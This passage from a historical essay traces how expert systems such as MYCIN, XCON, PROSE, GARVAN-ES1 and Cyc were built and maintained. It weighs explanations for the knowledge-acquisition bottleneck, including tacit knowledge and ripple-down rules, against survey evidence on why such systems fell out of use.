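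*Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a much later workshop report, blames both legal concerns and the 30 minutes of data entry. The builders' list of reasons includes the data entry time but not legal concerns. Yu and colleagues had mentioned legal implications only as an open question.

MYCIN's knowledge base went out of date soon after work on it stopped. Within five years, third-generation cephalosporins, a new group of antibiotics, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not cover the change. Up-to-date knowledge had helped MYCIN in the blind test, and keeping that advantage required someone to keep adding to the rules.

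The group chose its next medical project with these difficulties in mind. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. It replaced a form that doctors already filled in by hand and took only five to seven minutes at the terminal. Knowledge acquisition was also easier, because each trial had a written protocol that contained the core of the knowledge the program needed.

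### R1: building a program for Digital

A much longer record of an expert system in daily use comes from Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer. Customers chose from a long list of parts, so most of the machines Digital sold were one of a kind. Staff had to configure each order, which meant checking that it was complete and that its parts would work together, then drawing up a plan showing where each of the 90 or so components went. Digital had tried several times to write an ordinary program for the job, without success.

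John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took on the problem in December 1978. Digital would not pay for an expert system until it had seen one work, so he built a prototype first. The program was called R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON. McDermott (1980) explained in *R1* that most earlier expert systems explored several hypotheses until they found an acceptable one, whereas R1 used its knowledge to generate a single acceptable configuration. It worked forward from the order through about 1,000 steps, and its rules were detailed enough to settle each step without going back.

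One of the rules says, in shortened paraphrase:

> IF the program is fitting modules into the slots of a box,
> and the module it has chosen is a multiplexer terminal interface,
> and the module has no panel space yet,
> and a suitable row of slots has enough room,
> THEN turn to checking the panel space for a multiplexer.

McDermott's *The Formative Years* is an unusually frank history of the project. A Digital engineer had already divided the task into subtasks, and he supplied two detailed manuals. McDermott used these and a few conversations to write a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months. It correctly configured simple orders for one computer, the VAX-11/780. From its mistakes on harder orders, he estimated that it had about half the knowledge it needed.

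He then showed the program's output to Digital's configuration experts, much as PUFF's engineers had done with their physiologist. Discussing each mistake usually produced several new rules, because the experts remembered related situations as they talked. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules. Special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task, and the prototype had contained a third of the September total rather than half.

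R1 also needed eight to ten details about each of 420 components. Digital had no single source that listed them, and compiling them took another three person-months.

McDermott later thought the choice of computer had been lucky. Digital's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If the team had started with the PDP-11, he wrote, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

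### Accuracy in the test and in the factory

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results in batches of ten, and the engineers corrected the errors from each batch before running the next. R1 made 12 mistakes, all but two of them in details that human configurers did not normally work out. The experts thought R1 likely to do a better job than people, whose attention lapses. If each mistake affected a different order, R1 configured 38 of the 50 correctly, or 76 per cent, compared with the minimum of 75 per cent that McDermott had promised.

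Many people at Digital then expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent of orders right within a short time. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders it processed, which disturbed many people. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a typing mistake in the order, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. Excluding typing mistakes and misunderstandings, and assuming one report per order, R1 was at fault in roughly 24 per cent of orders.

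The program had therefore probably not got worse after its test. McDermott recognised in retrospect that fifty orders were too few to show its engineers most of the situations it would meet. He also warned that R1 would always make some mistakes. He contrasted finished programs, which by definition have no bugs, with experts, who are not finished until they die.

Accuracy did improve. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a page of university lecture notes, reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and that it saved Digital about $25 million a year. The savings figure is round and second-hand, and it is unclear whether it allows for the cost of maintaining the program.

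### The growth of the rules

The size of the knowledge base shows how much work lay behind that accuracy.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Program rewritten |
| December 1980 | 850 | New capabilities and missing knowledge added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models built in the United States, and some other machines |
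| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year |

The fall in 1980 came from a rewrite in OPS5, a newer version of the rule language. A straight translation would have taken a few weeks, but McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months reorganising the rules. They removed about 300, half of them by cutting repetition, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplifying methods. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece is necessary in a field like this but leaves a tangled knowledge base. The rewrite also exposed a failure of knowledge acquisition. McDermott had written two subtasks as fixed procedures because the experts swore they had explained everything about them. The experts were wrong, and the team had to replace the procedures with rules.

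Most of the rules added to R1 later in 1980 met new demands. Of the 350 or so added between June and December, only about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. Another 100 allowed for customers with special requirements, and 100 more planned the layout of cabinets in a room. The remaining 50 dealt with a misunderstanding about what the factories needed. R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which had been one of the main reasons for building it. But the factories assembled what they could of these orders and asked the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a plan of the completed machine. The engineers had R1 configure these orders a second time, without the parts that depended on the missing ones.

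The rule language made such additions easy. When two rules fitted a situation, the program generally applied the more specific one, so an engineer could handle an exception by adding a rule without changing the general one. McDermott reported that two of the new capabilities required virtually no change to existing rules. But this way of choosing rules probably also made the program harder to understand as it grew, because an engineer could not tell when a rule would apply without knowing which of several thousand others might take precedence.

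### The people who kept XCON running

Building and testing R1 took less than one person-year. In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 to look after it: a manager, three people who collected data about components, five who maintained and extended the rules, and three who worked on how the factories used the program. A full year of the group's time was more than twelve times the effort of building and testing R1, although some of it went into new capabilities.

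Most of the Digital engineers who took over XCON knew little about artificial intelligence. Polit, who worked on artificial intelligence at Digital, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To avoid the same trouble with later systems, Digital started a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

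Ordinary business software also took a lot of work to maintain. In a 1981 survey of American businesses, maintenance took up half of all programming and analysis effort. XCON stood out for how much of it changed. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program contained when it was tested in 1979. They wrote that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change.

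Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and began to write XCON's successor in it. The 1987 paper's assessment of how much easier the successor might be to maintain was a forecast, because Digital was still writing it. The knowledge had also become too complex for one person to maintain. According to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), Digital therefore divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range.

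### PROSE: the same problem without XCON's rules

Wright and his colleagues had studied XCON because they were building a configurer for AT&T. Their program, PROSE, handled equipment such as the DACS IV-2000, which routes digital signals between telephone lines and had perhaps 100,000 possible configurations. They considered maintenance the most serious drawback of XCON's production rules and chose a different way of representing knowledge.

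PROSE used a language called C-Classic, in which engineers describe each kind of equipment and the conditions it must meet. One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots, which hold either signal packs (circuit boards that carry the lines) or monitoring packs. Its description includes two formulas:

signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

signal packs = (lines ÷ 28) − common packs

A common pack is a bundle of power and interface circuits. With one common pack, a customer who wants 224 lines needs 224 ÷ 28 − 1 = 7 signal packs, which fill the shelf. If the customer also wants two monitoring packs, the other formula allows only five signal packs. PROSE then reports the conflict, and the customer decides which request to drop.

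Neither formula refers to a step in the program's work, whereas R1's multiplexer rule applied only while the program was fitting modules and told it to turn to another task. An engineer who changed such a rule had to think about both the hardware and the program's sequence of work. PROSE kept most of that sequence in separate code, so it could use the same product descriptions to generate an order or to check one that a customer had drawn up. C-Classic also compared the descriptions with one another when it loaded the knowledge base, which often exposed contradictions before anyone ran an order.

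Seven people delivered the first version in 1990, eight months after their first contact with its future users, although C-Classic already existed. The knowledge base made up only 15 per cent of the code for the DACS IV-2000. The rest was mostly conventional software, such as user screens and links to AT&T's ordering systems.

Wright and colleagues observed that some of AT&T's products changed at close to the 40 to 50 per cent a year that Digital had estimated for its own product knowledge, but each change took less work. When AT&T made sweeping changes to the DACS IV-2000 soon after PROSE's launch, the team had to edit only the knowledge base, and the pricing, engineering and customer-service parts of the program all used the new version at once.

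This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from the developers, who gave no figures for maintenance hours. The savings they listed were expected, not measured. AT&T also had an advantage over Digital, because its official engineering drawings already set out which configurations of a product were acceptable. Even so, the product experts could not yet easily update the knowledge base themselves. Most were not programmers, and AT&T still needed people who knew C-Classic to encode what the experts knew.

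## Why was expert knowledge so hard to extract and keep current?

Some of the yearly changes to XCON's rules followed changes in Digital's products, and no questioning of experts could have prevented those. But the configuration experts had also left things out in 1979, while swearing that they had explained everything. Philosophers, sociologists and expert-system builders have offered four explanations for such gaps, each with a different practical consequence. If experts know things they can't easily put into words, better questioning may bring some of them out. If skilled people don't follow rules at all, collecting rules from them won't reproduce the skill. If the knowledge belongs to a working community, an engineer has to observe that community. And if experts can justify a conclusion but not report how they reached it, the engineer should collect their corrections case by case.

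### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His term "tacit knowledge" refers to what a skilled person can do but cannot fully put into words. Most people, for example, can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot say how. Polanyi used cycling as an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist keeps from falling by steering into a curve whose sharpness, for a given tilt, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not be enough to keep a beginner upright.

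Feigenbaum thought that patient work on many cases could draw out what experts knew but had not put into words, whereas Polanyi thought that some of it would always stay unspoken.

In 1984 the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent tested whether people who learn to control a system also learn to explain it. Participants managed a simulated sugar factory, trying to hold its output at a target by changing the size of the workforce. With practice they controlled the factory better, but they got no better at answering questions about how it behaved. Verbal instruction improved the answers but not the control. People can therefore get better at a task without getting better at explaining it. The participants were beginners, though, so the result may apply less to experts such as medical specialists who teach students, who have had far more practice at explaining.

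Shadbolt's sessions with geology students also suggest that some knowledge is tacit, since the students could identify specimens they had said little about. Tacit knowledge explains well why the first versions of expert systems were incomplete, but it explains less well why rules that an expert had stated plainly and believed later turned out to be wrong.

### Do experts follow rules at all?

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, made the more radical claim that experts have no rules to report. On their account, a learner passes through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has set. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and a competent driver makes plans and worries about them. An expert driver just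 does what normally works, so an engineer who presses for rules will get the ones the expert used as a beginner. The brothers concluded that a program built from those rules might become competent but not expert.

They supported this with an informal experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result suggests that strong players don't need to reason step by step in words, though they might still follow rules without attending to them.

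The Dreyfuses' prediction about programs has fared worse. In the blind test on meningitis, MYCIN did about as well as Stanford's specialists using only rules. The Dreyfuses could fairly reply that a person had already examined each patient and decided what to put in the summary. They accepted that XCON performed as well as anyone, but argued that configuring a computer involves too many combinations for people to develop an intuition for it. That may be true, but unless someone specifies in advance which tasks people do by intuition, every successful program will count as an exception.

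Even if the Dreyfuses are right about how human experts work, they may be wrong about programs, because a program can reach an expert's answer by a different method. Their argument is strongest for the skills that MYCIN left to its users, such as noticing that a patient looks ill.

### Knowledge in shared practice

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the missing knowledge lay outside the individual expert. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published information alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone whose laser worked, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. People with working lasers did not always realise which parts of their knowledge were important. One laboratory had short electrical leads in its laser without realising that a longer lead would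 stop it working.

Collins later argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that expert systems seem to contain a whole skill because their users supply the missing parts without noticing. A doctor answering MYCIN's questions had to know what counted as a significant finding and when a laboratory result looked suspicious. Someone outside medicine could type in the same answers only if a doctor had already prepared them.

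The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among knowledge engineers in expert-system laboratories from the mid-1980s. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that they spoke of knowledge as a substance to "extract" from experts, and tended to blame the experts when extraction was difficult. They usually interviewed people, often a single expert, and seldom watched anyone at work, so they missed whatever the expert did without thinking of it as knowledge, including how colleagues divided up the work and whom they asked when unsure. Forsythe thought these omissions helped explain why the finished programs failed abruptly on unfamiliar cases.

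Forsythe's account fits some of the projects well. PUFF, for instance, inherited its one expert's readiness to diagnose diffusion defects. But she observed the builders and did not measure their programs, so her fieldwork can't show how much the interviews reduced the programs' accuracy. PUFF also worked, and the hospital used it daily.

Clancey, who had objected to the tiny certainty factors in MYCIN's meningitis rules, also came to doubt the idea behind knowledge engineering. *Representations of Knowing* (Clancey, 1992) attacked the "storehouse view of knowledge", which treats what people know as a stock of stored items. He belonged to the situated cognition movement. Its central claim, as summarised in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (1996), is that knowledge depends mostly on context, so descriptions an engineer collects beforehand matter less than what people develop while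 working on the problem. The same paper listed several tools that might cope with this, but noted that nobody had yet run the experiment needed to test them.

### One rule in GARVAN-ES1

The most detailed evidence comes from GARVAN-ES1, a program its builders had to maintain for years. It went into routine use in 1984 at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, where it added a written comment to thyroid test results to help general practitioners interpret them. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, notes that Buchanan counted it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use.

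The thyroid gland makes two hormones, T4 (thyroxine) and T3. When their levels fall, the pituitary gland releases more TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Low T3 and T4 with high TSH therefore usually mean that the thyroid is failing, while high T3 and T4 with low TSH suggest thyrotoxicosis, an excess of thyroid hormone. Pregnancy, medicines and other illnesses can all disturb this pattern.

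One rule dealt with thyrotoxicosis. The computer scientist Tim Menzies, in a 1999 survey of knowledge maintenance, reprinted an early version, which in paraphrase reads:

> IF thyroid hormone is very high, or borderline high (with or without a suppressed TSH),
> and the patient is not taking thyroxine and has not had thyroid surgery,
> and the doctor's notes mention antithyroid drugs or an overactive thyroid,
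> THEN the results are consistent with thyrotoxicosis.

A file of the program's rules, *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), contains what the rule became:

> IF EITHER TSH is missing, T3 is missing or only slightly low, thyroid hormone is very high, and the notes mention none of seven complications,
> OR one of four other patterns of raised hormone is present, and the patient has had no surgery or tumour and is neither known nor suspected to be taking thyroxine,
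> AND total T4 and a measure of protein binding are not both low,
> THEN the results are consistent with thyrotoxicosis.

The early version of the rule made seven tests when written out in full, and the later one made thirty. Some of the additions deal with missing results, which an expert describing thyrotoxicosis in general would be unlikely to mention. The last condition prevents a clash with other rules, in which low T4 and low binding indicate a shortage of the protein that carries the hormone. Better laboratory tests may also have required some of the changes, so experts' omissions may not explain all the growth.

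Editing rules in this way was risky. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* explains that engineers could easily add a rule to systems of this kind, but the addition invariably affected the system's existing behavior. By 1989 the GARVAN-ES1 file showed signs of this problem. Five rules carried the remark "possibly wrong see ken", and another had the impossible condition that T4 in one form was both missing and normal. That condition looks like a typing slip for a different measurement, and it probably did no harm because the rule before it covered the intended case.

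The file also supports Collins and Forsythe, since much of the knowledge in it concerned local habits and had little to do with thyroids. To check whether a patient was taking thyroxine, the program searched the doctor's notes for the drug's name and for misspellings such as "throxin" and "thryoxin". It treated anyone over 70, and all patients from two particular sources, as having another illness. A specialist asked to explain thyroid disease would be unlikely to mention any of this.

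### Justifying a conclusion

Paul Compton, who helped to build and maintain GARVAN-ES1, drew a different lesson from its rules. In *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) argued that experts never report how they reach a decision. Instead, experts justify the decision, and the justification varies with the situation. It is accurate and good enough in its own context, but problems start when an engineer writes it as a general rule.

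Suppose a specialist tells a colleague who suspected a normal thyroid that the patient has thyrotoxicosis "because the hormone is high". That is a good answer for this colleague, but the specialist would have pointed to something else if the colleague had suspected pregnancy. An engineer who writes down "if the hormone is high, then thyrotoxicosis" leaves out the alternative the specialist was ruling out.

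Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasoning. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. D'Agapeyeff, who surveyed the use of expert systems in British business, thought that written accounts of how people reach decisions could also be "mere post hoc rationalizations", so engineers who turned from experts to manuals could run into the same difficulty.

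In a 1980 review of research on verbal reports, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon concluded that people who talk while solving a problem can report reliably on what they are attending to at the time. They are much less reliable when explaining afterwards why they did something. Knowledge engineers who recorded experts thinking aloud therefore had more reliable evidence than those who only interviewed them.

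GARVAN-ES1's maintenance history doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a rule would also grow if the expert had forgotten the exceptions. Compton and Jansen's explanation differs from the others in that it led to a method other people could use.

### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's remedy was to keep every correction with the case that prompted it. In their ripple-down rules, the expert leaves a faulty rule unchanged and adds an exception, which the program considers only when that rule has fired. With ordinary production rules, an engineer would edit the faulty rule itself.

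Three patients in Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* illustrate how this works. The free thyroxine index (FTI) estimates the T4 available to the body.

| Patient | T3 | FTI | TSH | Another illness? | Correct comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | Low | Normal | Yes | Healthy thyroid, results disturbed by illness |
| 25 | Low | Low | High | No | Failing thyroid |
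| 41 | Low | Low | Slightly high | Yes | Possibly a failing thyroid together with another illness |

By default, the program concludes that a patient has no thyroid disorder. This is wrong for patient 2, so the expert supplies the correct comment and chooses low T3 and low FTI as the reasons. The program stores the new rule along with patient 2's results.

Patient 25 also has low T3 and low FTI, so the program gives her the same comment, wrongly. It then lists the differences between her and patient 2, and the expert picks the high TSH. That becomes an exception to the first rule. When patient 41 arrives, the exception fires and reports a failing thyroid. The expert disagrees, compares her with patient 25 and chooses the fact that she has another illness. The knowledge base is now:

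- IF T3 is low and FTI is low, THEN healthy thyroid, results disturbed by illness
  - EXCEPT IF TSH is high, THEN failing thyroid
    - EXCEPT IF the patient has another illness, THEN possibly a failing thyroid together with that illness

If the program processes patient 2 again, it still gives the right comment, because her TSH is normal and so neither exception applies. A rule can have several exceptions at the same level, which the program checks in turn. A later patient, number 79, had no TSH result, so the expert added a second exception to the first rule, with a comment that the doctor needed a TSH result.

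The expert only has to say what distinguishes one patient from another, and never has to define a disease. Specialists do something close to this when they justify a conclusion to a colleague. The structure also limits the damage a new rule can do, because the rule can change the comment only for patients who would otherwise have received the comment it corrects.

The new rule may still be wrong. Patients 25 and 41 also differed in TSH, which was only slightly raised in patient 41. GARVAN-ES1's own rules gave the combined comment only when TSH was slightly raised. For an ill patient with a very high TSH, they reported only a failing thyroid. The three rules above would give that patient the combined comment until an expert noticed and added another exception.

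According to Gaines and Compton, GARVAN-ES1 had some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. A version rebuilt with ripple-down rules needed about 550 simpler rules, and the builders added them at ten an hour, up from about two a day. Some of that gain probably came from doing the work a second time, when the builders already had the cases and the diagnoses.

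Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, tested a later version of the method in which a case can receive several conclusions at once. They replaced the human expert with a program that chose the distinguishing features, and used data on chess, noughts and crosses, and GARVAN-ES1's patients. When this simulated expert chose relevant features, the resulting rules made about as many errors as rules that a learning program had derived from the same data. When it chose at random, the rules did worse, so the method depends on the expert's judgement of which difference matters. A simulated expert can't show whether busy people will use the method well. The evidence on that comes from hospital laboratories.

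### Sixteen thousand rules

The first ripple-down system in daily use was PEIRS, which commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. Kang and colleagues report that an expert added every rule without help from a knowledge engineer, who was needed only to set up the data at the start. PEIRS grew from about 200 rules when it entered routine use to about 2,000 by the end. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked each comment. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

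Members of the PEIRS group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) reports that staff at one laboratory using the company's software added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the system interpreted 6 million cases. That is around 550 rules a month, or one for every 375 cases.

According to the appendix, pathologists took a median of a minute or two to add a rule. At that rate, 16,000 rules would take between 270 and 530 hours, or roughly 9 to 18 hours a month. The true total may be higher, since the median doesn't reflect how long the slowest rules took. Pathologists work this quickly because they have already spotted what is wrong with the comment and only have to select the feature. They learn the software in a few days.

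These figures are much better than anything XCON's maintainers achieved, and they come from ordinary use. But they also come from people with an interest in the method, including Compton, who owns a small share of the company. They show that laboratories kept using the software, but they don't measure the accuracy of the comments. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), a study of the company's logs, found that experts were still adding knowledge after years of use. In one knowledge base, which reached 3,000 rules over eight years, the work took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year.

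Ripple-down rules suit laboratory reporting unusually well because the results are already numbers in a computer, a specialist can tell at a glance whether a comment is right, and cases arrive in the hundreds or thousands, so gaps show up quickly. The method fits less well where the output takes a lot of work to construct. A British company, Erudine, used it to reproduce the behaviour of old business software, and according to the appendix, its analysts may have struggled because some of the required outputs were very complex. The method would also fit badly where nobody learns for months whether a decision was right.

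Somebody also has to check the conclusions. More than 80 per cent of patient-specific reports from the company's customers now go out without a human check, within limits that each laboratory sets. This saves pathologists a great deal of time, but a mistake in one of those reports goes uncorrected unless a doctor complains.

Ripple-down rules have spread more slowly than their results might suggest. In all but one of the industrial uses listed in the appendix, a key person had already worked with them. Compton, in *Paul Compton's home page*, says that people often assume the rules must be doing something more complicated than they are, so his 2021 book includes detailed worked examples. The lasers Collins studied also spread through people who had worked with one.

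### Brittleness and the Cyc project

Ripple-down rules repair a program after it fails, so they don't prevent the first failure on a new kind of case. Expert systems often failed badly on such cases. A program that performed well on familiar problems would give absurd answers when a case lay slightly outside its knowledge, which researchers called brittleness. This was hard to prevent partly because, as *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* points out, most practical systems face far more possible data patterns than any expert will be asked about. Most of these patterns may never occur, and experts begin to speculate when engineers ask about unfamiliar ones.

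Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, blamed brittleness on a lack of common sense. His examples included a medical program that might diagnose measles when asked about a rusty old car. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in Texas whose staff entered everyday knowledge by hand, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. His staff tried to write down in advance what every program would need, whereas Compton's experts recorded only what a particular case required.

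Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts Cyc at about 30 million assertions after some 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never became the general foundation that would stop other programs from being brittle, and the hoped-for switch from manual entry to learning by reading did not happen. This is strong evidence that writing down common sense by hand takes far more work and money than Lenat expected, though it doesn't prove the task impossible. Language models have since learned a good deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it fact by fact.

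## Was knowledge acquisition really what held expert systems back?

Tacit knowledge and local practice may explain why a program lacked something its expert knew. But most expert systems may have fallen out of use for other reasons, and to find out, researchers had to trace the programs some years later.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, examined what became of the first wave of commercial programs. He started from a catalogue of applications compiled in 1987, traced an important subset by telephone, and collected details on each. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

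Gill concluded that these systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they missed their technical or economic targets. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

A user's refusal or a change of priorities has little to do with getting knowledge out of an expert. Losing developers and struggling with maintenance are harder to classify, because much of maintaining an expert system is acquiring knowledge after delivery. A company that could not update its rules after losing the one person who understood them might reasonably have described this as a staffing problem, while Feigenbaum might have called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

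The catalogue also limited what Gill could find. It listed commercial applications, so it would probably have left out a project that collapsed because the expert could not explain the job. His survey is good evidence about why working systems fell out of use, but is of little use for understanding projects that were never finished.

### Builders picked the easy problems

For *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins interviewed people who built expert systems at 15 organisations around 1987, including British Coal, Shell and several consultancies. They chose organisations likely to have interesting experience and left out the banks, which they thought were not yet ready to talk. They did not present the sample as representative.

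D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that eliciting expertise had not been difficult for the simpler business applications, "since these applications would otherwise not have been built", although researchers had said for years that it was very difficult. Companies avoided projects where the expertise looked hard to pin down and chose from the many easier ones. Academic courses warned that experts were forgetful, inarticulate and quick to tire, but the builders reported that experts were generally articulate and seldom tired of talking about their skills.

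British Telecom's program for repairing the circuit boards of office telephones was typical. It took seven interviews, less than ten days of the expert's time and 14 weeks of work by an engineer who had never built an expert system. Three repair centres used the finished program, which had 270 rules. At an ICI factory that coated plastic film, the expert had already written a guide to faults, but the operators found it hard to follow and did not use it. The knowledge engineer spent about four months turning the guide into a program that led operators through the diagnosis by asking them questions.

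The largest program they described was for the Department of Health and Social Security, which reviewed the performance of regional health authorities every year. The accountants Coopers & Lybrand built it in three person-months, with 8,000 rules, and the department's own staff later extended it to 11,000. That is more rules than XCON had in 1987, but the counts are not really comparable, because different shells count rules differently. Much of the knowledge acquisition had also happened before anyone thought of an expert system. Committees of doctors, economists and others had already chosen 450 performance indicators, and the department had drawn flowcharts of the combinations that mattered.

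Cullen and Bryman also questioned the bottleneck in a 1988 study. The British evidence weakens the claim that knowledge acquisition was what usually stopped projects, but it is compatible with a bottleneck that acted earlier, when companies decided what to attempt. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins saw very little sign of companies using expert systems to pursue their main objectives, and if builders avoided hard tasks, there would be few failures on them. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins themselves blamed the slow progress on weak management commitment, secrecy, poor organisation and fear of the technology and its costs.

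Few expert systems were in use at all. According to a review of *XSEL's Progress* (1989), a book by Enid Mumford and Bruce MacDonald, the research firm Ovum counted about 150 British organisations doing serious development work in 1987. Of 16 companies it interviewed, only four had an expert system in operation.

### Systems without users or sponsors

Most British teams had two or three people and relied on one local manager, whom D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins called the "father" of the project. When he moved to another job, the project often withered. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins considered this the main reason some large developments failed.

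Mumford and MacDonald's book is about XSEL, a program that Digital built in the 1980s to help its sales staff, as XCON helped its factories. The publisher's description, reprinted by the bookseller Powell's, presents XSEL as a success and credits the involvement of its users. McGraw Hill's business-school case *CompuSys* gives a much less favorable account of what may be the same program. The case disguises the company and calls the program Config, so the identification is a guess. It rests on the dates, the purpose and the fact that Config's leaders based it on an earlier success, much as XSEL followed XCON.

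Config was meant to give sales representatives error-free configurations before they quoted a price. A few representatives tried a prototype in the winter of 1981–82 and complained that it was slow, hard to use and not connected to the system they used to prepare quotations. The engineers did not manage to connect the two until 1985, and even then, representatives who used Config took longer to prepare a quotation than those who did not. Three financial analyses between 1982 and 1987 put the project's net present value (expected gains minus costs, discounted to the present) at between $41 million and $56 million, presumably on the assumption that the sales force would use it.

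By 1990 the sales force still had not adopted Config, and executives were writing memos asking to cancel it. In 1992 one of its two leaders died and the other left, and a new vice president stopped the project because it was expensive and "nobody really wants" it.

None of the complaints in the case concerned missing or wrong configuration knowledge. If Config was XSEL, the favourable book appeared while the program's champions were still in charge, which may partly explain why the accounts differ. Config's sponsors kept it going for a decade although it was unwanted, while projects in Britain that might have been useful ended when they lost a sponsor. How long an expert system lasted is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its knowledge.

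Several studies found that expert systems needed to fit in with other software. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, reviewed eight programs they had helped build at Nokia's research centre from 1986 onwards. All but one had to be part of a larger piece of software to be useful, and the screens and connections could easily take more work than the expert part. They cite Millett and Powell, who found that stand-alone systems annoyed users by making them retype data the company already held. MYCIN would have done the same to doctors. Nurminen and colleagues also cite Duchessi and O'Keefe, who examined three successes and three failures. Two of the successes were really database applications with a small expert component.

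Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson, whose work Nurminen and colleagues summarise, used statistics to test nine possible causes of success across 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont. The importance of the problem and the quality of the developers mattered, but support from managers and the difficulty of the problem did not. If knowledge acquisition were the main limit, systems for harder problems should have done worse. But most of these systems were very small and had a single developer, so they probably needed little support from managers, and few of them can have dealt with really difficult problems.

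### The market that did not arrive

The firms that sold expert-system software and hardware had troubles of their own. Gill recalls a forecast of a $4 billion market that turned out to be about ten times too high. Paul Harmon, editor of the trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, estimated in *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) that American vendors of expert-system tools earned about $80 million from their products in 1989, or about $105 million including consulting. These figures exclude hardware and companies' in-house work, and Harmon admitted that his method was "less than scientific".

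A year earlier he had expected vendors to sell 7,000 mid-priced tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but they sold about 4,500 and 237. Yet by his estimates the vendors' product income had grown by almost a fifth, and he thought that several thousand small and medium-sized systems were in use in American companies. He announced that "the AI winter is over", a term the field used for a collapse of interest and money. But mentions of expert systems in print fell steeply through the 1990s.

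Some of the vendors' losses came from hardware. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations built to run it. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the 1980s boom with the present one, explains that general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers and soon overtook these machines at much lower cost. Corporate buyers also wanted their expert systems on mainframes, where many employees could use them at once.

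Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT master's thesis based partly on more than twenty interviews, examined why the vendors struggled. She listed academics with little management experience, confusion over whether to sell products or consulting, products that did not work with clients' systems, and failure to notice that companies were moving to personal computers. Most of these mistakes could have ruined any young software firm. But she also found that vendors had sold tools that customers lacked the expertise to use, a problem close to the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

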